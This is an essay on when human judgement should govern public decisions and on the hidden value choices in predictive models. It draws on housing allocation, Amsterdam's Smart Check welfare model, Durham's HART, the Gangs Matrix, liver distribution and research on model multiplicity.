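In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), the legal scholar Courtney Cox challenges the assumption that people can provide explanations that software can't. Cox says that people who demand explanations want "aligned" ones, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. Opaque software often can't provide these, but Cox argues that conscientious judges often can't either, because of "normative uncertainty". They may know all the facts and still not know what they ought to do.

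A housing officer could be in the same position. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that waiting time should decide between A and B, and 40 per cent that need should. She thinks that refusing A would be a grave wrong if need should decide, say 10 on some scale, and that refusing B would be a lesser wrong if waiting time should, say 3. The expected wrong of housing B is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and of housing A 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. So it may be rational to house A, even though she thinks B probably has the stronger claim. It is controversial, however, whether anyone can measure wrongs on one scale across different moral views. If she then writes to B that severity of need comes first, she gives a respectable justification, but not the reasoning behind her decision.

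This is a good reason not to demand more of software than of judges. It doesn't defeat the argument from answerability, because B's household also wants someone to answer for the result. An officer who hedged can still do that, and she could explain the hedge in her letter.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that when moral considerations conflict tragically, it is sometimes welcome for a machine to decide and for no person to be responsible. That might spare the officer some anguish, but it doesn't help the household that wants an answer.

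A person who sets the policy can answer for the decision. A councillor who voted for w = 0.6 can show B's household how the weight decided the letting and explain why the council adopted it. An officer who only applies the weight may be less able to defend it. Answerability fails if nobody consciously chose the weight, or if the household can't find out who did.

### Who is entitled to choose

A wise and articulate stranger could choose between A and B and explain the decision perfectly, and B could still ask what business it was of hers. The argument from authority goes as follows:

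1. Whoever settles an open choice for other people imposes on them a ranking of values that they could reasonably reject.
2. Only someone with authority over the matter may do this.
3. Software has no authority of its own, and engineers don't gain any by building it.
4. So someone with authority has to settle the choice.

Wang describes how engineers end up making such choices for self-driving cars. The car's planning software scores each possible path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the resulting weights reflect a defensible judgement about who should bear which risks.

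Wang contrasts this with a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules and recorded how each affected deaths, regional inequality and transport distance. They could then eliminate rules that did worse on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. Once somebody adopts a rule, it ranks the candidates for each liver automatically.

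The liver study also suggests the main objection to using this argument to require a person in each case, which is that a public body with authority to settle the trade-off can adopt a rule and have software apply it. The person reviewing a case may also lack that authority. Newham's councillors had statutory power to decide how waiting time should rank against need, whereas an officer has only the discretion that the council grants. An officer who reweighs waiting time and need for A and B without that discretion oversteps her authority, as the minister did in *Tameside*. Cox notes that the legal scholar Aziz Huq sees judgements encoded in software as a safeguard against "personalistic or arbitrary state action".

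Under the argument from authority, a person with the right standing must set the policy. Such a person must also decide each case only where the law or the organisation has reserved that decision for someone in particular, such as a judge or a patient.

### Attention to the individual, and noise

No rule can anticipate everything that might matter about an applicant. Solove and Matsumi (2024), two legal scholars, argue that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative facts, which changes the nature of the decision itself. They also think that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. Their case can be put in this form:

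1. A fair decision takes account of everything important about the person's situation.
2. An automated system considers only what its designers had it record, mostly things it can count.
3. A person can notice what the record leaves out.
4. So a person should look at each case.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows the appeal of involving a person. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, couldn't get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. Nobody found that the check had flagged her by mistake until one conscientious official looked into it. That was an error of fact, but the argument extends to choices where several options are defensible. Suppose B looks after a disabled neighbour every day and would have to stop if the council housed B across town. The form has no box for this, but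 an officer who learns of it may find that the choice has changed, or that a third value now matters besides need and waiting.

Unlike the arguments from answerability and authority, the argument from unforeseen circumstances requires someone who can examine each file, because a policy can't list circumstances that its writers didn't foresee.

The strongest objection is that people who review individual cases also judge them differently from one another. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise" and describe an American study that gave 208 federal judges the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 of them, and sentence lengths also varied widely.

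Where there is a correct answer, the authors of the book divide the average squared error of a group of judgements into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the judgements scatter around their own average. Nobody can calculate bias in an open choice, since there is no correct answer to measure from. But comparing several people's decisions on the same file can still give a measure of noise.

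Suppose each housing officer has a personal view of w, and these views are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The officers who put w below 5/9, about 78 per cent of them, would give the flat to B, and the other 22 per cent would give it to A. Every one of these decisions is defensible, so the variation isn't error in the ordinary sense. But if the office assigns files to officers at random, A and B are in a lottery that nobody has told them about, in which A has a 22 per cent chance of getting the flat and B has a 78 per cent chance. A council could hardly defend this if it had already rejected an open lottery for the flat.

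Giving people more chances to object may not help. In the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines pupils who have rightly received low grades. If mostly wealthy parents appeal, and human reviewers give way, the appeals will add errors instead of removing them. Huq concludes that a review should examine the system's overall performance as well as single cases. Solove and Matsumi themselves warn that people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output.

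A narrower role for the officer would avoid much of the noise. She could look for circumstances that the policy didn't foresee, such as B's neighbour, but not reweigh need and waiting time for ordinary applicants. Newham's provision for special cases worked roughly this way. Officers could still disagree about what counts as special, but the council could compare their decisions and give them guidance.

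### Judges who could stand in the other person's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2018), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a reason for human judgement that would still hold if machines became better at it. They argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be liable to the same kind of judgement. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be tried by a jury that includes someone like him. That knowledge makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. A machine can't go to prison, so if criminal judgement has to be reciprocal in this way, a person must give it.

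The reciprocity argument doesn't depend on how accurate software is, which makes it more durable than most. But it is easier to accept for juries than for housing offices. Jurors are ordinary citizens who serve briefly, whereas a housing officer with a secure salary and a mortgage may have almost no chance of joining the waiting list. If it is enough that she could join it in principle, reciprocity is too easy to satisfy to guarantee much sympathy, but if she needs a realistic chance, many human officials fail the test too.

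Reciprocity also has no special connection with choices where several options are defensible, since it would require a human jury even when the evidence allows only one reasonable verdict. It does require people in each criminal trial, because condemning someone has to be reciprocal. When flats are shared out, by contrast, residents who vote on a weight that might one day apply to them already have much of the reciprocity that the argument requires.

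### Better decisions and human decisions

Huq examined four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and wider harms to society. He concluded that none of them supports such a right. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, with limits on automation that depend mainly on what the technology can do. His proposal concerns decisions that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data for good predictions, such as welfare and bail decisions.

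Huq shows that insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city abandoned the tool and returned to human selection, which found far fewer defective pipes. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese draws on Huq's conclusion to suggest that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

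"Better" is easy to define for water pipes, because workers can dig and check, but it is harder to define for A and B. In the narrow statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if about 30 per cent of the households to which it gives a 30 per cent risk of homelessness become homeless. Counting later events could not show in the same way that w = 0.6 is well calibrated. Huq's broader standard also covers due process, privacy and equality, which might rule out some weights. It would still leave a range of weights, and within that range neither A nor B could claim anything under a right to the better decision.

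Cox makes a similar objection. In her view, people who argue for better decisions assume that designers know what "better" is, or that if they don't, they can just pick an objective and build it in. She thinks just picking is irrational because it ignores what is at stake if the objective is wrong. For example, a program built on the more probable view of the officer who was 60 per cent confident in waiting time would house B every time, however grave the possible wrong to A. A program could do the officer's calculation if someone supplied the percentages and the scale of wrongs, so the problem isn't inherent to software. Cox notes that some engineers are already working on systems that remain uncertain about their objectives.

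Huq and Cox both think the useful question is when people should be involved, since people design every system. Cox asks what the right "scope of choice" is, meaning whether to resolve the uncertainty once for many cases or separately for each case or issue. The scope can change the result. For example, an exception might apply only if two conditions hold, and an official might be 60 per cent confident of each, for unrelated reasons. She will grant the exception if she decides each condition separately, but refuse it if she considers them together, because she is only 36 per cent confident (0.6 × 0.6) that both hold.

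Cox doesn't claim to have a general answer. For self-driving cars she favours a broad rule, because nobody has time to deliberate in the moment and even human drivers rely on rules of thumb. She thinks courts may be different, because part of their purpose may be to work through hard cases. A housing list has something in common with both. An officer has time to think about A and B, but there will be another flat next week, and the applicants for it can fairly expect the council to weigh need and waiting time as it did before.

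## The value choices inside a data-driven system and why they are hard to see

Anyone can see how the housing formula balances need against waiting by looking up w. If the council replaced the formula with a model trained on old files, there might be no such number. The model would still rank A and B, but its balance between need and waiting would come from design choices, the decisions people make while building a system. Some design choices have a correct answer, such as how to read a date of birth. Others are as open as the choice between A and B, although the people making them may consider them technical.

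Suppose the council wants a model to flag households for urgent rehousing. Its developers have to make at least eight choices, and a council could defend more than one option for each.

| Design choice | Two answers a council might defend |
|---|---|
| What to predict | Homelessness within a year, or illness caused by bad housing |
| Which records count as the truth | Households the council accepted as homeless, or households that reported losing their home in a survey |
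| Which people to learn from | Everyone on the list, or only households that an officer has visited |
| Which features to use | Include rent arrears because they predict eviction, or exclude them so that paying the rent never counts against a household |
| Which errors cost more | Missing a family that loses its home, or using up scarce help on one that would have coped |
| Which fairness measure to satisfy | Flag the same share of every ethnic group, or miss the same share of those in each group who become homeless |
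| Where to put the threshold | 0.2 or 0.5 |
| How to display the score | An exact percentage, or a coloured band |

### Choosing a target and a record of the truth

The legal scholars Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, follow choices like these through three criminal-justice tools:

- The Gangs Matrix, which London's Metropolitan Police created after the 2011 riots, lists people thought to be at risk of involvement in gang violence and gives each a "harm score".
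- The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted people arrested in Durham into high, moderate and low risk of offending within two years. Only those at moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that spared them prosecution and a criminal record if they kept to a four-month contract.
- SyRI combined records from several Dutch government bodies to flag people for investigation over suspected tax and welfare fraud.

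HART's developers had to turn "dangerousness" into something a computer could count. They chose to predict whether someone would offend within two years, and treated an offence as serious if it involved violence. A different period, or a different definition of "serious", would have put some people in other groups. Since Checkpoint was meant to rehabilitate people, the developers could also have tried to predict who would gain most from it, rather than who was likely to offend.

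They then needed records of who had offended. No such records exist, because many crimes go unreported and many offenders are never caught, so the developers used arrests instead. Yeung and Harkens object that police arrest some innocent people and never arrest many offenders, so the tool should at least be called an arrest predictor. Barabas (2020), in *Beyond Bias*, similarly argues that American data reflects where police direct their resources rather than how much crime people commit.

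Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 out of 100 young men commit a minor offence in a year. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 10 of the offenders there, compared with 5 in the second. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would be 100 per cent accurate when tested against arrest records, but it would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky as the second even though the rate of offending was the same in both.

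The law may rule out some of these choices. English public law requires officials to ignore irrelevant considerations. A custody decision can depend on whether someone is likely to offend on bail. Yeung and Harkens argue that an official could not lawfully detain someone based only on a forecast of re-arrest, because re-arrest is different from offending on bail.

Choosing whom to include matters just as much. Police could add someone to the Gangs Matrix if more than one source of "reliable" intelligence supported it, which could include evidence that the person was related to someone on the list or had shared social media posts that mentioned a gang. The list also included victims, with a harm score of zero, and people with no convictions. The UK's data protection regulator found that the police had broken the law, partly because the list did not distinguish victims from suspects. In the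 SyRI case, a court in The Hague held that the state had intruded too far into private life by linking so much personal data.

### What a threshold says about errors

A risk score decides nothing until somebody sets a threshold, the score at which the output changes from one decision to another. Let p be the probability that a household will become homeless. The council can act now or wait. If it acts for a household that would have coped, it makes a false positive, at cost C_FP. If it waits and the household loses its home, it makes a false negative, at cost C_FN. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

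expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of waiting = p × C_FN

Acting costs less when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a family that needs help is as bad as helping one that doesn't, the threshold for offering help is a 0.5 probability of need. If missing a family is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. A household with an estimated probability of 0.35 gets help only under the second threshold. Better data might change that estimate, but it could not show whether missing a family is four times as bad or only twice.

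The formula works only if p is an accurate probability, each kind of error does the same harm to everyone, and the council can help every household above the threshold. If the council has only one flat to let, the supply of housing sets the threshold, however harmful anyone thinks each error is. But any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. Much machine-learning software uses 0.5 by default, which amounts to treating a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

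HART's developers chose the ratio deliberately, because they considered it "worse to misclassify a dangerous offender as harmless" than to make the opposite mistake. Yeung and Harkens reply that an arrested person is entitled to be presumed innocent, so the state should worry more about wrongly calling someone dangerous. If they are right, constitutional principle rules out some of the ratios the developers could have chosen. Their argument is strongest for detention before trial, which HART did not decide. HART controlled access to the Checkpoint programme, though a person who missed out on it could end up in court.

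They also make a criticism that doesn't depend on the presumption of innocence. Checkpoint excluded both high-risk and low-risk people, so police could not offer a place to a moderate-risk person wrongly rated high-risk, while the same error made no difference to a low-risk person's eligibility. The developers had weighed errors by danger to the public, but the tool's output determined who could enter a rehabilitation programme.

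### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long argued about the same problem. They call it inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
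4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People should demand far more evidence for the claim about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. The threshold formula expresses in numbers how the evidence required depends on the harm a mistake would do.

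In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step of Rudner's argument. He thought scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them. In the housing case, developers would report a probability of 0.35 and let the council set the threshold. This is good advice about thresholds, but Rudner had already answered it as a general defence of value-free science. He pointed out that someone who reports a probability of 0.35 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.35.

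Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows how much can depend on judgements made before anyone calculates a probability. It describes pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks exposing the public to a poison. An official who receives only the finished risk estimate can't undo that judgement by choosing a cautious threshold. A council that receives a probability of 0.35 is in much the same position if the developers have already decided which old cases count as homelessness.

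In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but must not replace evidence. For example, a councillor may call for a lower threshold because homelessness is so harmful, but she must not raise A's predicted risk because she wants A to get the flat.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, called Smart Check, is unusually well documented. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers who first decide which applications to send to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's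 assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, questioned the model's target, asking why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

The city tested whether the model treated different groups alike, which meant deciding what "alike" was. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, compares four measures for the original model:

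| Measure | Question it answers | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of those who needed no investigation did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | What share of those it flagged needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

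Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken.

The measures diverge partly because the groups' base rates differed. The base rate, b, is the share of a group whose applications really needed investigation according to the labels. Lighthouse's figures imply about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. Let h be the hit rate, the share of those faulty applications that the model catches, and FDR the false discovery rate. Then, for any group:

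false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × h

The first fraction is about 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had the same hit rate and the same false discovery rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and it is closely related to the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstated the point in claiming that reducing one bias always increases another. But where base rates differ, no model that makes false positives can equalise all three quantities in the formula.

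The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that is wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigation. That aim is reasonable, but it can leave innocent people in one group more likely to be investigated than those in another. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would face a 37 per cent chance of investigation and an innocent Dutch applicant 28 per cent, because only 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, against 53 per cent of Dutch applicants. Someone who cares most about how the city treats an innocent person would instead equalise the false positive rate, the proportion of innocent people in each group who are flagged. These percentages of innocent applicants also came from caseworkers' earlier judgements, which the city admitted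 were subjective.

In its first test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the developers gave past cases different weights in training, that gap almost disappeared. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

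In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. That November the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

The threshold may have been part of the problem. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, which may be less cautious than it sounds, because over half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications needed investigation, and that nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07 / 0.93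 to correct for the lower base rate gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of 9 per cent. By the threshold formula, flagging people at 9 per cent makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating a sound one. The city wanted to spare people needless investigations, so it may have built in nearly the opposite of its intended priority. The real base rate is unknown, so this is only an illustration, but Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was too low.

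Elected councillors had little say in any of this. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, told reporters that councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. A year earlier, a panel of welfare recipients and advocates had called for the city to drop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city had taken some of the panel's advice about features, such as leaving out age, but developers could not meet its objection to the system's purpose by adjusting the model.

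### Liver allocation

The American liver study that Wang uses as an example handled its value choices differently. Its companion page, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, describes seven schemes for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. One of them ranks most candidates across the country by a single formula:

score = severity of illness − λ × distance from the donor hospital

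λ plays the same role here as w in the housing formula, and at λ = 0 distance doesn't count. Suppose one candidate has a severity score of 35 and is 500 nautical miles away, and another has a score of 28 and is 100 nautical miles away. They tie when 35 − 500λ = 28 − 100λ, so λ = 0.0175. The sicker candidate gets the liver if λ is below that value, and the nearer one gets it if λ is above.

The researchers ran each version of each scheme 20 times on records of real patients and organs from 2010 and 2011, and published the average results. Wang explains that policymakers could then discard the dominated versions (those off the Pareto front) without settling any dispute about values, and choose among the rest.

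This is a good division of labour, but the researchers still make some value choices. Whether a policy is dominated depends on which outcomes they record. A scheme that causes more deaths and more flights than another is dominated if only those outcomes count, but it may not be if rural patients' access also counts and the scheme improves it. The severity score is a value choice as well. Bertsimas and colleagues tested the standard score against their own machine-learning model of who would die or drop off the waiting list within three months. In simulation, their model prevented an average of 418 deaths a year. That is strong evidence for the model if the aim is to prevent deaths, but it doesn't show that livers should go to the patients closest to death rather than to those who would gain the most years of life.

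In February 2020, the United States adopted a version of another of the seven schemes, acuity circles, which offers livers to candidates in widening circles around the donor hospital, with priority for the sickest. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports that critics complained the scheme ignored population. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while a circle of the same size around Salt Lake City covers mostly empty country. Another of the seven schemes draws its circles by population instead of distance, and researchers had already simulated its effects, so people could argue about a specific alternative.

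### Why the result looks objective

The last design choice is how to show the result to the person who will use it. The Gangs Matrix displays red, amber or green on an officer's phone. HART returned a risk category. Neither display shows how close someone was to the next category, so two people with almost the same score can look very different if a threshold falls between them. An exact score, such as 0.35, looks like a measurement and does not show that another choice of records would have produced 0.28. Yeung and Harkens could not establish whether front-line staff using any of the three tools automatically received an explanation with the score.

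People who call such a score objective may mean that it is accurate, that anyone who followed the same procedure would get the same answer, or that nobody's values influenced it. A program can usually guarantee that the same file gets the same score, but this consistency does not show that the score is accurate or value-free. The housing formula gives the same ranking every time at w = 0.6, and it would be just as consistent at w = 0.4.

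The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison explain in *Objectivity* (2007) how consistency of this kind became a scientific ideal. Early scientific atlases showed idealised specimens, and their makers were proud of the judgement that went into them. In the nineteenth century many scientists came to distrust that judgement and tried to let instruments record nature without interference, an ideal Daston and Galison call "mechanical objectivity". One of their examples is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing splashes of liquid as neat, symmetrical shapes until he saw from photographs how irregular they were. The camera removed the error caused by his taste for symmetry, but someone still had to choose what to photograph and which pictures to publish. In the twentieth century, Daston and Galison argue, scientists began to value trained judgement again, for instance in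 reading X-rays.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials often rely on numbers out of weakness rather than power. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for comparing costs and benefits when rival agencies and companies attacked its decisions on dams and waterways. An unelected official can defend a calculation more easily than a personal judgement. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". A housing officer who tells B "the system ranked you second" has the same protection, even if a colleague chose the weights last year.

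Value choices are also hard to trace to anyone when many people built the system. In the first part of their article, Yeung and Harkens cite Sarah Brayne's five-year study of the Los Angeles police, which found that people made decisions at every stage, from collecting the data to writing the programs and acting on the results. Each person contributes a small part, and nobody has to take responsibility for the ranking.

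High accuracy makes a system seem more objective, but a test of accuracy compares the model's predictions with the labels its developers chose, so it can't show that they chose the right labels. Even if HART had predicted arrests perfectly, its predictions about crime could still have been wrong. Developers also choose how to measure accuracy, and Yeung and Harkens cite a count of 31 measures of quality in frequent use. Developers often lack the outcomes they would need for a proper test. If police detain someone, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released.

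A published number can depend on analysts' choices that readers don't see. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to penalise darker-skinned players more, and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of additional variables, such as a player's position. Neither the teams' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained much of the variation in results.

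The red-card question is factual, so the study doesn't show that the teams had different values. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the results weren't randomly scattered either. But a reader who saw only one team's report could not have known how much the answer depended on that team's choices. Likewise, an officer who sees only one model's score can't tell how much it depends on the developers' choices. Even developers who make the same value choices may build equally accurate models that disagree about a particular person.

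### When code makes choices easier to inspect

The usual reply is that the values behind human decisions are even harder to see. A caseworker may not know why one application looked suspicious, and two caseworkers may differ without anyone noticing. A program, by contrast, applies one threshold to everybody, and anyone with access can read it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that software could make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided the law requires organisations to keep the necessary records.

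Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its Smart Check model, and outsiders could see the threshold of 0.56 and the chosen fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that officials also ran the journalists' tests on applicants' real data, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. While testing the model, the city also examined its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. When it ended the pilot, it returned to relying on those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision, and that it restored a process with its own biases.

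The police tools are much weaker examples. The Metropolitan Police disclosed some of the factors behind the Gangs Matrix but not their weights, saying only that they were part of a "complex scoring system". One factor was the opinion of a local intelligence manager, so even a formula applied uniformly would have reproduced any differences between managers. The public knows how HART's developers weighed errors largely because a senior officer at the force that used it wrote a master's thesis about the tool and put it online.

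So the reply holds where outsiders can get the code, the training data and the threshold, and someone has written down the reasons for them. Code can show that a threshold is 0.56 but not why anyone preferred it to 0.7. Smart Check also used a method that shows how much each feature adds to an applicant's score, but such an explanation treats the labels as given. The system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data the model used but gives neither the threshold nor the fairness measure. The entry marks the system as out of use, but still claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

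Applying the same code to every case has limits too. A developer's odd view of rent arrears affects every file, not just those one caseworker handles. The same code can also treat groups differently as the applicants change, as the pilot showed when the bias reversed. Amsterdam was unusually open about its system, but when it reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test cases.

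## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Amsterdam could not reproduce its split between training and test cases, which matters because a model depends on exactly which records its developers train it on. Two teams can choose the same target, features and threshold and still build models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity. For a household near the threshold, getting help may depend on which model the council happened to keep.

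### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman named the problem after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he imagines an analyst looking for the best equation that uses only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 combinations, and usually many of them fit the data within 1 per cent of the best. No variable appears in all three of his sample equations.

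The same thing happens with other methods. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

Breiman worried about explanation, because when equally good equations rely on different variables, the fit alone can't show which variables matter. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it also can't show which model generated the data. Such models may still give each person the same answer, but the person being assessed has more reason to worry when their answers differ.

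### Counting the people affected

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, count how many people are in this position. They start from a baseline model, h₀, which is the one an organisation would normally use. Let R(h) be the share of people that a model h gets wrong. The near-best set, often called the Rashomon set, contains every model of the chosen type for which:

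R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

The margin ε might be 0.01, or one percentage point. Somebody has to choose it, and a wider margin includes more competing models. The margin is there because a model that does slightly worse on old data may do better on new cases.

Suppose three models, P, Q and R, each give a yes-or-no answer for ten people.

| Person | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
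| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4 to 10 | Right | Right | Right |

Each model is 90 per cent accurate, and P is the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival model gives a different answer from the baseline. Here it is 30 per cent, because Q or R differs from P on persons 1, 2 and 3. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change by switching from the baseline to one rival. It is 20 per cent, because switching to Q changes the answers for persons 1 and 2, and switching to R changes those for persons 1 and 3.

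Two models can give opposite answers about someone only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. For P the limit is 2 × 0.1 + 0, or 20 per cent, and this example reaches it. Less accurate models can disagree about more people. Marx and colleagues construct a case with four models, all 75 per cent accurate, in which everyone's result depends on the choice of model and no model of that type is more accurate.

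They also measured real data on COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17 per cent of people, and the choice among near-best models affected 44 per cent. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores, counting a person as affected if a rival model moves the score by more than a chosen amount. (Researchers have also used a pair of equally accurate models in an admissions experiment, to test how far reviewers follow a score.)

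Ambiguity counts a person even if only one rival in a thousand differs. Cooper and colleagues took another approach in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), which asks how likely two models from the same training procedure are to agree about someone. Developers retrain the model B times on different samples of the data. If B₀ of the models answer no and B₁ answer yes, then:

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

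With ten models that split 7 to 3, this is 1 − 42/90, or about 0.53. That is a poor score, because full agreement scores 1 and an even split of ten models still scores 0.44. With more models, the score for an even split approaches 0.5.

### Prison releases in Catalonia

The COMPAS figures suggest that the choice of model decides a great many cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a larger study, found much less disagreement between models. It examined RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons since 2009, which rates a prisoner's risk as low, medium or high based on 43 features, such as education and age at first offence. Judges consider staff evaluations based partly on these ratings when they decide on parole.

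The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as recidivists only if they committed a new crime within five years and returned to prison for it. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29 per cent of whom returned.

Their models were simple scoring sheets. Each adverse feature adds a whole number of points, or none, and a total above a cut-off predicts a return to prison. The researchers ran a search program from ten different starting points to find models whose error was within one percentage point of the lowest it had found, and whose error rates were as similar as possible across age, sex and nationality groups. They pooled 78 such models.

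Two models drawn at random from this pool gave the same answer about a random person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people. The splits over the remaining 30 per cent were usually lopsided. Two models disagreed about 9 per cent of all people, which is about 30 per cent of these contested cases, and a split of 64 to 14 would produce that rate. The models weren't near-copies of each other, since the points they gave to the same feature varied widely.

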